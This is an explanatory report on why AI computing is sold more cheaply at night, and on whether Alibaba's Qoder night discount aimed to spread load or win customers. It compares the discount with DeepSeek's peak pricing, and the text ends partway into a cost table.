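The night rate on Alibaba's flagship model was twice as high under the November rules as in June, while the daytime multiplier was 0.5x in both cases. A job with a base charge of 100 Credits cost 10 Credits on Qwen3.7-Max on the first discounted night and 20 on Qwen3.8-Max under the November rules. The actual difference depended on how many tokens each model used.

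Qwen3.8-Max was also no longer Alibaba's newest flagship after the company released a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November. 钛媒体's *Qwen4-Max预览版已首发上线阿里Token Plan* reported that Qoder and QwenWork already offered the preview. The launch discount was for Alibaba's separate Token Plan. 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max预览版* (2026) reported that subscribers paid 20% of the usual price and new customers 10%, but did not mention particular hours for the discount.

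Developers who paid by the token also got a lower price at any hour. EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026) found that Alibaba listed Qwen4-Max in Singapore at a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max for both input and output tokens.

Qwen4-Max probably had no night rate in Qoder when it came out. Under Qoder's rules from a few days earlier, every unlisted model kept its standard multiplier, and the news reports on the launch describe no Qoder discount. Qoder had given both the preview and the finished version of Qwen3.8-Max a night rate from the first day. Qoder may have added one for Qwen4-Max later in November.

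## Why can AI computing be sold more cheaply at some hours?

A provider of AI computing needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and an idle chip costs it almost as much as a working one. When demand drops at night, the provider can run extra jobs for little more than the cost of electricity. How large a night discount makes sense depends on how far demand drops and what else the provider could do with the chips.

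### The cost of an idle chip

If a chip sits idle between 02:00 and 03:00, the provider can't sell that hour the next afternoon, as Zhu points out in *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026), an engineering paper from New York University. Some jobs can wait for a better hour, but requests from people waiting for an answer have to run when they arrive, as they do in the scheduling model of *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026). In one example, a fifth of the serving chips' capacity stays free for sudden bursts, so demand that would fully occupy 1,000 chips requires 1,250.

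The provider also can't wait until the morning rush to add chips, because each chip first has to load the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), which often run to tens or hundreds of gigabytes. According to Zhu, loading takes seconds to minutes. Providers therefore keep enough chips loaded for the busiest hour, plus a margin in case the forecast is wrong.

In Zhu's illustrative examples, a chip costs $2.50 an hour to have, and electricity costs 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip draws 0.25 kilowatts when loaded but idle and 0.7 kilowatts at full load, so its electricity costs 1.6 cents an hour when idle and 4.6 cents when busy. Putting an idle chip to work therefore adds about 3 cents an hour to the $2.50. Real figures differ by chip and country, and cooling adds to the bill, but electricity would have to cost many times more for the increase to be large compared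 with the cost of having the chip.

### Peak-load pricing

Electricity companies faced this problem long before AI companies did. The French economist Marcel Boiteux published a pricing rule for it in 1949, and the American economist Peter Steiner developed the idea further in 1957. The rule separates two costs. The running cost, c, is the cost of supplying one more unit with equipment that is already there. The capacity cost, b, is the daily cost of enough extra equipment to supply one more unit. If the equipment is full by day and partly idle at night, the prices are:

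Night price = c

Day price = c + b

The provider has to buy more equipment to supply one more unit of computing during the day, but an extra unit at night adds only the running cost. Day customers therefore pay for all the equipment. This is less unfair than it may look, because the provider would need just as much equipment without the night customers.

For example, a hypothetical provider gets 100 jobs by day and 40 at night. Each chip can do one job by day and another at night. A chip costs $48 a day whether or not it is used (b), and each job adds $1 of running cost (c). The provider needs 100 chips for the daytime jobs, so it spends $4,800 on chips and $140 on running them, or $4,940 in total. If it charged a single price, it would need $35.29 a job to cover that. Under the rule, it charges $49 by day and $1 at night, and takes in the same $4,940.

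At the single price, one customer doesn't run a night job worth $10, although it would cost the provider only $1, while another runs a day job worth $40, although it costs the provider $49. The rule fixes both problems. It also gives day customers a reason to wait until night, and the table shows what happens as more of them do.

| Jobs moved from day to night | Day jobs | Night jobs | Chips needed | Daily cost | Income at $49 and $1 |
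|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 | $4,940 | $4,940 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 80 | $3,980 | $3,980 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 | $4,460 | $2,540 |

Each of the first 30 jobs to move to the night saves the provider a chip. After that, the night is busier than the day, so every further job requires another chip but brings in only $1. With 50 jobs moved, the provider loses $1,920 a day, because the discount was so deep that it shifted the peak to the night instead of flattening it.

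When both periods are full, the customers of both share the capacity cost. The two prices must add up to 2c + b, or $50 here, and the provider sets the gap between them so that demand doesn't exceed capacity in either period. If a gap of $10 were enough to keep 70 jobs in each period, the provider would charge $30 by day and $20 at night.

The savings in the table also assume that the provider can get rid of chips it no longer needs. If it has already bought 100 chips and cannot get rid of them, moving 20 jobs saves nothing and cuts its income by $960 a day. It gains only if new customers use the daytime capacity the 20 jobs freed. That may happen quickly if the company is growing fast or turning customers away.

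### Why night prices stay above running cost

In the example, the night price is about 2% of the day price, while Qoder's deepest night discount cut its price to 20% of the normal rate. A company that wants a profit has no reason to lower its price to its running cost unless competitors force it to.

Zhu works out how much such a company would cut its off-peak price. Suppose the most that each customer who can wait would pay is spread evenly between nothing and the daytime price. A lower off-peak price brings in more of these customers but earns less from each. Profit is highest when the off-peak price is halfway between the daytime price and the running cost. With a daytime price of $100 and a running cost of $2, that is $51.

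This is close to the market price for batch work, which providers complete within a day instead of at once. Zhu took a snapshot of a large directory of AI models on 31 October 2026 and found that the median batch price was exactly half the standard price. The match may be partly luck, since the formula depends on customers being evenly spread, and Zhu warns against treating it as a law.

By this measure, Qoder's 60% and 80% discounts were deeper than a seller with little competition would choose. When Qwen3.8-Max came out in August, its night rate was exactly half its day rate, but Qoder lowered the night rate a month later. The deeper discounts could reflect competition, or a wish to win customers at the expense of profit.

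Qoder's discount also depended on the time of day, not the actual load. Zhu simulated a week on 512 chips to compare a fixed price for customers willing to wait with a program that changed this price every 15 minutes and moved chips between models as demand changed. On the five ordinary days, the program earned only 2.5% more than a fixed half price. On a day when a new model doubled demand for the largest model, it earned 38.4% more, mostly by moving chips. A fixed night discount therefore approximates load-based pricing reasonably well on a normal day, but poorly during a rush.

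Another approach is to charge by how quickly the customer wants an answer. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models a seller with two tiers of hardware. Customers in a hurry choose the faster tier, and the rest choose the slower one. In the model, the seller earned 26% to 66% more profit than with the best single tier. The model uses the measured behaviour of Nvidia chips, but its customers are hypothetical.

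Slower service can be cheaper to provide, even at midday. A chip works on many requests at once, and a larger group of requests produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer for their next token. In Zhu's three example models, the capacity that produces one token for a customer who needs fast service could produce 1.24 to 1.51 tokens for a customer who accepts slower service.

Batch service doesn't suit agents well, though. An agent needs the result of each step before it can start the next, so a job of 100 steps could take months if every step took a day. A night rate suits QoderWork better than a batch price because the whole job can wait until 22:00, but the model has to respond promptly once it starts.

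### How far demand falls at night

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba researchers, analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Model Studio, where Alibaba Cloud sells access to AI models. Demand peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. The swing was especially large for a model that completes code as programmers type, which makes sense because most programmers sleep at night.

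The same study suggests that a general price cut may be a poorly targeted way to even out demand. For one of the models, 29 of the 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests. Alibaba Cloud could probably reduce that model's peak demand more by making a deal with a few of those 29 than by offering everyone a discount.

Demand for the group's internal chips also follows a daily cycle. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines six months of records covering 155,410 chips that Alibaba's departments share. The departments requested many more chips by day than late at night, both for training and for live services. Reserved but idle capacity reached 10,000 chip-hours around midnight, or about 6% of the chips if that figure is hourly. These clusters are separate from the public model service, and most of their live work is tasks such as recommending products, so they are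 only indirect evidence about QoderWork.

Data from other companies show how much demand varies during the day. Zhu used 30 days of data from a public marketplace for AI models, where the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. Microsoft has published the time and length of individual requests to its Azure cloud from 2023 and 2024, according to *AGFT* (2025). *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a 24-hour Microsoft trace in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average load. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's own account of 24 hours in February 2025, when it used at most 278 eight-chip machines for inference and 226.75 on average.

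The last column below shows how busy the chips would be on average if a provider had exactly enough for the peak.

| Data | Daily swing | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| Public marketplace (Zhu) | Busiest hour 2.6 times the quietest | 69% |
| Microsoft trace (Gao and colleagues) | Busiest minute 1.7 times the average | 59% |
| DeepSeek (Atlas Cloud) | 278 machines at the peak, 226.75 on average | 82% |

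The rows measure different things, so they are a poor basis for comparing the companies. The Microsoft figure includes short spikes that an hourly average would smooth out. DeepSeek counted the machines it had assigned to inference, and requests may have varied more than the number of machines did. Still, in all three rows, between about a fifth and two-fifths of the capacity goes unused over a day, not counting any extra capacity kept as a safety margin.

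A provider with customers around the world may have no quiet period at night. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.48 billion requests on a global marketplace with more than 4,000 machines and found no pronounced daily pattern, which they attribute to its worldwide customers. So the case for a discount at 22:00 Beijing time depends on how many of the chips' users live in or near China's time zone.

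It is also unclear why Qoder priced Sunday afternoon the same as Tuesday afternoon. 证券时报's *时报观察 DeepSeek试水峰谷定价 算力精细化运营料成常态*, a newspaper commentary from August 2026, describes chips in China as idle at weekends as well as at night, but gives no figures. If weekend demand for Qoder's models was as low as the commentary suggests, the company missed an easy chance to use idle chips.

Much of the idle time in AI computing comes from reserving chips for rarely used models, whatever the hour. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.1% of the 779 models on Alibaba's marketplace received only 1.35% of the requests but had 17.7% of about 30,000 chips reserved for them, and those chips sat mostly idle. The researchers built a system that lets up to seven models share a chip by switching between them partway through an answer. In a trial on the marketplace, it cut the number of chips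 used for a group of models from 1,192 to 213. Alibaba Cloud says it has since added the core technology to Model Studio.

*ModelLess* (2026) describes similar waste in other rarely used services. Releasing a chip after 60 seconds without a request would have freed 47.8% of the chip time in an ordinary week, and more than half of the freed time came in stretches of over an hour. A night rate on Qwen3.7-Max can make use of chips holding unpopular models only if the provider first loads Qwen3.7-Max onto them.

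### Other work for idle chips

Instead of selling cheap inference at night, a provider can use its spare machines for its own work. DeepSeek reduces the number of machines that serve customers at night and uses the rest for research and training. Based on its figures, this freed an average of about 51 machines, or 410 chips, over the day. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek assumed a rental cost of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the freed chip time was worth about $19,700 a day.

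This raises the lowest price that makes sense at night. If the invented provider could use a chip overnight for training it valued at $20, a night job would have to bring in at least $21, not $1. A company with a long queue of training work therefore has little reason to sell computing cheaply at night.

Training can also use spare capacity on chips that are serving customers. Gao and colleagues, who include researchers from Alibaba, replayed a day of real requests on eight chips and found that the chips used only 18.9% of their computing power on average. They then built a system in which a model in training practises agent tasks on the same chips that serve customers, whose requests get priority when demand surges. In tests with up to 64 serving chips, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as with a fixed set of training chips, and customers' requests stayed within their time limits. *HyGen*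 similarly runs bulk jobs, such as producing training data, on the same machines as live requests.

Alibaba also sells idle chips to its own departments at a discount. Li and colleagues describe a system called SpotGPU, in which departments release chips they don't currently need and low-priority jobs use them at a lower price. The original users can take the chips back at any time. With this system, the share of chips assigned to a job rose from 68% to 93%, so much of the capacity that looks spare in these clusters is already assigned.

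Customers in other time zones could also use computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle at night. A San Francisco office day falls almost entirely within the Beijing night, and sending text across the Pacific adds only a fraction of a second to a task that takes an agent an hour. Qoder's American customers would use spare capacity during the Chinese night only if the international and Chinese versions shared chips. If the international version ran on separate chips mainly for American users, the discount would have applied when those chips were busiest.

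### Is cheap electricity at night the reason?

The words "peak" and "valley" in the discount's Chinese name come from electricity tariffs, which might suggest that Alibaba was passing on cheaper night power. 钛媒体's *Deepseek调价居然和电有关？* (2026) argues that the timing of computing is essentially the timing of electricity use. It draws on a new tariff for businesses in Zhejiang, where Alibaba has its headquarters.

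Zhejiang's electricity tariff took effect on 1 July 2026, a week after the discount began. Its five price levels are in the ratio 2.05 : 1.85 : 1 : 0.4 : 0.2. The second-highest price applies from 16:00 to 23:00, but in summer and winter the highest price replaces it from 18:00 to 22:00. Zhejiang has so much solar power that electricity is plentiful at midday and scarce after sunset, so the province dropped its old morning peak. The article recommends moving computing to midday or late at night.

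These hours match Qoder's discount poorly. Between 22:00 and 23:00, Qoder charged its lowest rate while Zhejiang's businesses paid nearly twice the normal price for electricity. At midday, when the province wanted factories and data centres to use more electricity, Qoder charged its full daytime rate. The rest of the discount window, from 23:00 to 08:00, matches the tariff better.

The tariff may not have affected QoderWork at all. Xiang and colleagues report that Model Studio runs in dozens of regions and zones around the world, so a job from Beijing could run far from Zhejiang.

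Electricity is also too small a part of the cost to explain Qoder's 60% to 80% discount. Suppose Zhu's 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour is the normal price and a busy chip draws 0.7 kilowatts. The chip's power costs 8.4 cents an hour at Zhejiang's high price and 1.8 cents at 0.4 times the normal price. The difference is under 7 cents on a chip that costs $2.50 an hour, or less than 3%. The gap between the very highest and lowest prices is 3.4% of the chip's hourly cost. Doubling the normal price to allow for cooling and more expensive power would raise that to about 7%.

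A data centre's grid connection may also limit how many chips it can run at once, in which case it cannot buy more power at busy hours at any price. The 钛媒体 article cites the research firm Gartner's view that the supply of electricity now limits AI computing. When power is the limit, it counts as part of the capacity cost, b, and the expensive hours are those when the chips are busiest, regardless of the electricity tariff.

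### Do customers move their work?

Electricity companies have tested how people respond to prices that change by the hour. In 2010 the economists Ahmad Faruqui and Sanem Sergici reviewed 15 such experiments with households. Ordinary time-of-day prices cut peak demand by 3% to 6%. Very high prices on a few critical days cut it by 13% to 20%, and by 27% to 44% when households had devices, such as smart thermostats, that responded automatically.

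The discount's effect on the provider depends heavily on whether 5% or 30% of day jobs move to the night. Suppose the invented provider charges about $35 per job at all hours, then cuts the night price by 60% to $14. The 40 jobs that already ran at night now bring in $840 less a day. If 5 of the 100 day jobs move, the provider loses another $105 on them and saves $240 by needing five fewer chips, which leaves it $705 a day worse off. Even if new night jobs filled all 50 chips that are still idle at night, they would bring in only $650 more than they cost to run. If 30 jobs move, the provider loses $630 on them but saves $1,440 on chips, so it almost breaks even without any new jobs.

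Qoder's position was somewhat better, because its subscribers paid a fixed monthly fee and got no refund for Credits they saved at night. That also gave many of them little reason to move their work to those hours.

Agents' work should be easier to shift than cooking or heating, because delaying it doesn't leave anyone in a cold room. A program with a scheduler, like QoderWork, resembles the household with the smart thermostat. Alibaba's own departments readily accept a discount on work that can wait. In the records that Li and colleagues studied, 98.6% of bulk inference jobs ran at the cheaper low priority, although higher-priority jobs could interrupt them. Only 0.4% of jobs in which developers were working at a screen ran at low priority.

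Office work with QoderWork falls between the two. A weekly competitor report can run at 02:00, but a presentation for a 16:00 meeting can't wait until that night, and many users would want to see a draft and ask for changes. The saving was also small, and few office workers would delay a report they needed that afternoon to save their employer 15 or 40 cents.

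## Was the discount meant to spread the load or to win customers?

Qoder probably used the discount mainly to win and keep customers, and chose the night because computing cost it least then. Alibaba was short of chips in 2026, so it had good reason to move work from day to night. But Qoder also cut daytime prices and gave away free use at any hour, which would have added to the load at the busiest hours.

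### Alibaba's stated reasons

Alibaba presented the discount as a benefit to users. In the July press release, Qoder's founder described it as another way for developers to plan long jobs. Qoder states in its rules that the aim is to help people "get more from every Credit".

Qoder came closest to mentioning load when it introduced its next flagship model. In July, it wrote that the night rate would help users "make the most of off-peak compute hours", and in August it changed this to "low-traffic hours". The phrases show that the company regarded the window as a quiet period, but not that it wanted to move daytime work there.

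iFeng was more direct, writing on 24 June that the discount was meant to lower users' costs and improve the allocation of computing resources. It did not attribute this explanation to anyone, but much of the article repeats Alibaba's notice, so the explanation may have come from the company. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber went further, interpreting the discount in its headline as "A new solution from Alibaba for AI's growing load" (*Alibaba'dan yapay zekânın artan yükü için yeni çözüm*).

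Qoder compared its pricing with that of electricity grids to present time-of-day pricing as a familiar idea that was new to AI coding tools. It did not claim that its own peak load was a problem.

### How short of computing was Alibaba?

The shortage began well before the discount. In March 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced price rises for AI computing and storage. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI computing and storage prices by up to 34%* (2026) put the increase at 5% to 34% for AI chips such as the Zhenwu 810E, from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, and at about 30% for a file storage service. Alibaba Cloud's notice, *Price adjustment for AI compute and storage services* (2026), attributed the increases to surging demand and rising hardware costs. The new prices took effect on 18 April, though existing customers kept their old prices until their next renewal. Caixin's *Business Brief (April 17)*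 (2026) counted three price-rise announcements from Alibaba Cloud in four days that month, after similar moves by its Chinese rivals Tencent and Baidu.

TechNode also reported that Alibaba Cloud was moving scarce chips towards services that charge by the token. That gave the company a stronger reason to care about low demand at night. Customers who rent a whole chip pay for it even when they aren't using it, but when customers pay by the token, Alibaba bears the cost of idle hours.

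On 13 May, six weeks before the discount began, Wu Yongming told investors that Alibaba could not keep up with demand and had many customers waiting. According to VectorShift's transcript, he also said that the company had raised its token prices and that "there isn't a single card on our servers that is idle". A card is a circuit board that carries an AI chip.

Wu's remark is good evidence that Alibaba had found a use for every chip, but weak evidence about how busy the chips were at night. Taken literally, it would mean that a night discount had no spare capacity to fill. But Wu was answering a question about the return on Alibaba's investments, and DIGITIMES Asia also read the remark as a sign of high returns in *Alibaba faces mounting margin pressure as AI investments accelerate*. A chip that a customer has rented, or that holds a model ready for requests, counts as in use to an investor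 even if it does little work at 03:00. Alibaba's own researchers had found that requests to Model Studio fell sharply in the early morning.

The shortage continued after the launch. Wu said in the August earnings call that he expected demand for computing to keep outstripping supply, according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. The finance chief, Xu Hong, attributed part of the cloud business's higher profit margin to its pricing power in a tight market. In November, management described the shortage as worldwide and especially severe in China, according to AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*.

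Alibaba was spending heavily to catch up. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives capital spending of 67.7 billion yuan for April to June, 75% more than a year earlier. Part of the increase came from higher component prices, and Wu had said in May that a new server cost twice as much as a year earlier. At that price, 75% more money would buy about an eighth fewer servers. This is a rough guide because Alibaba also bought other equipment, but its spending figures overstate how quickly it was adding capacity.

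*云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) put spending in the next quarter at 50.5 billion yuan, up 60% from a year earlier. Demand was still growing quickly, and EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reported that cloud revenue grew faster than the 45% of the previous quarter. Wu warned in November that Alibaba might lower its long-term building targets, but he attributed this to changing government policies on computing.

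Alibaba had customers waiting, so it could quickly sell any daytime capacity that QoderWork users gave up by moving jobs to the night. Free daytime use also cost Alibaba more during the shortage, because it took up chips that a paying customer wanted.

### The American workday

Alibaba announced the discount to international users on X on 23 June, the day it began, telling people in the Americas that "off-peak covers most of your workday". Shen (2026), in *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*, judged the timing "a calculated move to capture American users". Shen inferred this from the hours and the post, and cited no confirmation from the company. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba bought in 2016.

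The discount's hours alone don't prove that Alibaba was targeting Americans. New York is 12 hours behind Beijing in summer, so almost any discount that covers the Chinese night also covers the American day. Qoder also did not adjust the window for American clock changes. If it had planned the discount around American office hours, it would more naturally have set the window in American time.

The advertising is better evidence that the discount was meant to win customers. Qoder wrote in a press release heading that the pricing "lands on the Western workday", and it labelled the hours for the American west coast "Your workday" in the table of local times in its rules. Qoder may well have chosen the hours to suit the Chinese night, but it clearly saw their appeal to Americans and advertised it from the first day.

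Alibaba's discount could move work in China from day to night. Americans could get the same discount without changing their hours, so it could bring Qoder more American use but could not shift existing American use to a quieter time.

### Qoder's position among its rivals

Qoder already led the Chinese AI coding market. The research firm IDC put its 2025 share at 47.6%, more than Zhipu, SenseTime, Tencent and Baidu combined, the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报 reported in July 2026. Qoder only launched in August 2025, so the figure probably includes Tongyi Lingma, the older assistant that became Qoder CN.

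Qoder already had almost half of its home market, so it had more room to grow abroad. 钛媒体 describes the creation of the Qoder team as the signal that Alibaba was entering global competition in AI coding. Shen said Alibaba hoped to win developers from its rivals Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu, or Z.ai, was also a supplier, because Qoder sold access to its GLM-5.2 model. The July night rate on GLM-5.2 could attract people to Qoder, but it would not have helped Alibaba promote Qwen over Zhipu's models.

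Alibaba has not published Qoder's total revenue, but Alibaba Cloud's *2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* reports that over 70% of it came from business customers. That limits how much the discount could have achieved through individual subscribers alone, although businesses on the Teams plan could use it too. Businesses are less likely to run their office work at night to save a few cents per task, so in China the night rate probably appealed more to individuals and to companies with automated jobs.

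Alibaba's management was openly willing to give up profit for growth. In the May call, Wu said the cloud business's main goals were to increase token use and gain market share, and that its profit margin was secondary. He expected annualised revenue from AI models and applications to rise from 8 billion yuan to 30 billion by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) also reported that he was putting AI growth ahead of profit. 都市快报 cites a Goldman Sachs report that describes Chinese AI companies in general as accepting short-term losses to gain scale.

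These statements explain why a company short of chips would still sell some computing cheaply. Alibaba could charge more to customers who had no good alternative, such as those already renting its chips, and less to people who might otherwise choose a rival's agent. Most of the model and application revenue in May came from direct access to models, where prices had risen, and the smaller part came from software subscriptions such as Qoder's.

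Qoder also used discounts to introduce new models. When Qoder halved the price of Qwen3.7-Max in May, it said it wanted everyone to try the model as soon as possible. In the first week of June, Qoder (2026) cut the price of MiniMax-M3, a model from another Chinese company, from 0.4x to 0.2x. Neither offer depended on the time of day.

Alibaba may also have had a technical reason to get people onto its newest models. 钛媒体 reports that the Qoder and Qwen teams worked together on evaluation, data and trial releases, and that Qwen models were trained on agent tasks in Qoder's software. More use of a new Qwen model could show both teams where it failed. This would help explain why Qoder kept moving the night rate to newer models, but Qoder has not given it as a reason.

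### Do the same machines serve China and America?

The discount could win American customers and fill quiet Chinese chips at once only if requests from both countries ran on the same machines.

The invented provider from the previous section pays $48 a day for each chip and $1 to run each job. Suppose it offers Americans a price of $7, about a fifth of its usual $35, and wins 30 jobs a day that run during the Chinese night. On shared chips, the jobs bring in $210 and cost $30 to run, for a gain of $180 a day. If the provider has to buy 30 chips in America to run them, the chips and running costs total $1,470, and it loses $1,260 a day.

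Alibaba could keep the two groups apart. It has 105 availability zones (groups of data centres that can operate independently) in 32 regions worldwide, according to The Story Thailand's *Alibaba restructures to accelerate global AI and Infrastructure expansion*. Qoder does not disclose its chips' location in either the press release or the discount rules.

There are some signs that Qoder's Chinese and international versions shared chips. In July, Qoder gave both versions the same off-peak hours. If each version had its own chips and mostly local customers, a discount designed around load would have needed different hours for each. In August, Qoder called the Chinese night "low-traffic hours" in an offer for its international site. Either the international version shared chips with China, or many of its users were in Asia, or Qoder had reused wording it wrote for Chinese customers.

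Wu told investors in August that Qwen3.8-Max was already running for outside customers on systems built from T-Head's Zhenwu M890 chips. In May he had said that limited production capacity in China was holding back the use of T-Head's chips. Alibaba may therefore have put most of these chips in Chinese data centres, but it has not said so, and it could serve the same model on other chips elsewhere.

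Alibaba could also send American requests to nearby chips first and use chips in China only when the nearby ones were full. The discount would then fill some idle capacity in China and add to the peak in America.

Even with shared chips, the plan would work less well as it became more popular, because if Qoder won enough American customers, the Chinese night would no longer be quiet and Alibaba would have to reduce the discount or buy more chips. Qoder ended the night rates for its two original models but introduced others on newer models, so there is no clear sign that it ran out of night capacity.

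### What each explanation predicts

The two motives would lead to different pricing. A company that wants to spread its load has to charge less at night than during the day and has no reason to make the busy hours cheaper, while one that wants customers may cut prices at any hour, especially on newly launched products.

| | To spread the load | To win customers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
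| Daytime prices | Stay the same or rise | May fall too | Halved on Qwen3.7-Max two days after launch, restored in August |
| Free use | Only at night | At any hour | At any hour |
| Models covered | Those that use the most chips by day | The newest ones | Mostly new models, with older ones dropped |
| Length of the offer | As long as nights are quiet | Often short | Some open-ended, some with fixed dates |
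| Hours | The quietest ones | Those that suit the customers | Ten a day, but six for Service Accounts |
| Buyers covered | The heaviest users first | Users of products the company wants to grow | Qoder and Meoo users |

Daytime prices are the clearest evidence of Qoder's motive. On 25 June, Qoder halved the daytime rate for Qwen3.7-Max, which gave users less reason to wait until night. It may have done this to avoid complaints from subscribers who had just lost the previous sale price. In the July press release, it even advertised the all-day discount to people in Asia, whose work it would most have wanted to move to off-peak hours if load were its main concern.

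The July pricing of the new flagship points the same way. Its early version cost 90% less than the standard rate during the day, even though chips were in short supply. The return to full daytime prices in August is more ambiguous. It widened the gap between daytime and off-peak prices on Qwen3.7-Max, which would help spread the load, but it also came as Qoder replaced the new model's launch offer with a finished product.

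The order of the promotions suggests that Qoder wanted to keep attracting customers but could no longer sustain discounts at its busiest hours. In June, September and November, it withdrew an offer that worked at any hour and within a day introduced or improved a night rate.

The week-long break in the Ultimate tier's discount is harder to explain by load. Night-time demand in China was presumably no higher that week than before or after, so Qoder more likely planned the promotion in two parts. It could still have needed the chips for something else that week, such as a training run.

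The narrower window for Service Accounts is the best evidence that load mattered. Qoder would have had little reason to exclude 22:00 to 01:00 from that window if it had wanted only to attract more customers. Demand is probably still fairly high late in the evening, when many people are at their computers, and Qoder may have accepted the extra load from people but not from programs.

The June discount did not cover the large Model Studio customers who could have moved the most work to off-peak hours, which fits less well with the idea that Alibaba wanted to spread the load. But Alibaba could more easily try out night prices on Qoder and Meoo, where it controlled both the software and the billing.

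Alibaba does not appear to have published figures on how much work moved to the night or how many customers the discount brought in. It did not mention either in its June-quarter results, and Qoder's pages on the discount have no such figures.

The only available measure of whether the discount won customers is Qoder's total number of users, which is a poor proxy. Qoder claimed more than 5 million users in early August. By late September it claimed more than 8 million, along with hundreds of thousands of business customers, according to 钛媒体. The growth followed free calls, free Credits and a new desktop program, so there is no way to tell how much of it came from the night discount.

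The share of tokens used between 22:00 and 08:00, before and after 23 June, would be much more informative if Qoder broke it down by country. A fall in Chinese daytime use with a matching rise at night would show that the discount had spread the load. If use rose mainly among Americans during their working day, the discount would have brought in new business instead.

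## How do other AI companies charge by time of day?

DeepSeek, which sells access to its models by the token, charges developers twice as much during weekday office hours in Beijing as at other times. Zhipu and Anthropic have kept their subscription fees the same but made subscribers use up their allowance faster at busy hours. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio charge less at any hour if the customer accepts a slower answer.

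### DeepSeek's night discount of 2025

DeepSeek began varying its prices by time of day on 26 February 2025, sixteen months before Alibaba's discount. Between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, developers paid half the usual price for its V3 model and a quarter for its reasoning model, R1, according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Slashes API Call Prices by Up to 75% During Off-Peak Hours* (2025). The discount applied to DeepSeek's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

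DeepSeek said it wanted to encourage people to use the quiet hours. Bloomberg (2025) described the aim as reducing spikes in demand. DeepSeek had resumed selling API credit only the day before, and warned that daytime computing capacity was still tight.

The News' *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* reported that DeepSeek's off-peak window ran from 16:30 to 00:30 GMT. In winter that was 11:30 to 19:30 in New York and 08:30 to 16:30 in San Francisco, so American developers could get the Chinese night rate during their own day, as Qoder's American customers could a year later.

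The discount lasted a little over six months. On 21 August 2025, Blockchain.News' *DeepSeek AI Pricing Changes* (2025) reported DeepSeek's announcement that the discount would end at 16:00 UTC on 5 September. That was midnight in Beijing, half an hour before the next nightly discount would have started. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), an email to developers, presented the price change together with V3.1, a single model that replaced the separate reasoning and non-reasoning models. For the next eleven months, DeepSeek charged the same prices at all hours.

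### The June plan and the August price rise

On 29 June 2026, six days after the QoderWork discount began, DeepSeek emailed developers a plan to double its prices at peak hours, Yicai reported. The peak hours were 09:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time every day. A million output tokens from V4-Pro, DeepSeek's flagship, would cost 12 yuan during those hours and stay at 6 yuan the rest of the day. DeepSeek planned to start in mid-July, when it expected to release the finished version of V4. It said the change was meant to allocate resources more reasonably and make the service more stable.

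The plan surprised people because DeepSeek had been driving prices down. In May it set off a price war by making a temporary 75% discount on V4 permanent, according to Jiang (2026) in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*.

The change did not take effect in mid-July. On its pricing page, DeepSeek had promised only to announce a date, as karozieminski (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*. When DeepSeek released the finished V4-Pro on 13 August, it published a different and much higher tariff. DeepSeek (2026) set the new prices to start at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, which was midnight on 17 August in Beijing.

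DeepSeek's new tariff kept peak prices at twice the off-peak ones, as in the June plan, but raised both. 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别"极致性价比* (2026) compared the old and new prices and found that even the off-peak price of output had more than doubled, to 13.5 yuan. That is more than the 12 yuan DeepSeek had planned in June for peak hours.

DeepSeek gave the same reason as in June, which Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* translates as a wish to "allocate resources more reasonably". That explains the gap between peak and off-peak prices but not the general increase, since the June plan would have created the same gap without raising off-peak prices. Analysts at BOC International (China), quoted by 证券时报, gave financial reasons for the increase, arguing that inference was becoming more expensive and that higher prices would help model companies earn more from each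 unit of computing.

Other Chinese companies had already raised their prices. The Standard cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the average Chinese model cost 4.9 yuan per million input tokens and 21.9 yuan per million output tokens in the second quarter. V4-Pro was still cheaper than average off-peak (4.5 and 13.5 yuan) but more expensive at peak hours (9 and 27 yuan).

### One job at both rates

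The 100-step agent job from the first section illustrates the tariff's effect on cost. The agent reads 9.9 million tokens that the model has already processed and 200,000 new ones. If it also writes 100,000 tokens and caching works perfectly, the job would cost the amounts in the last column. The other three columns of figures give V4-Pro's prices in yuan per million tokens.

| V4-Pro tariff | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Cost of the job |
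|---|---|---|---|---|
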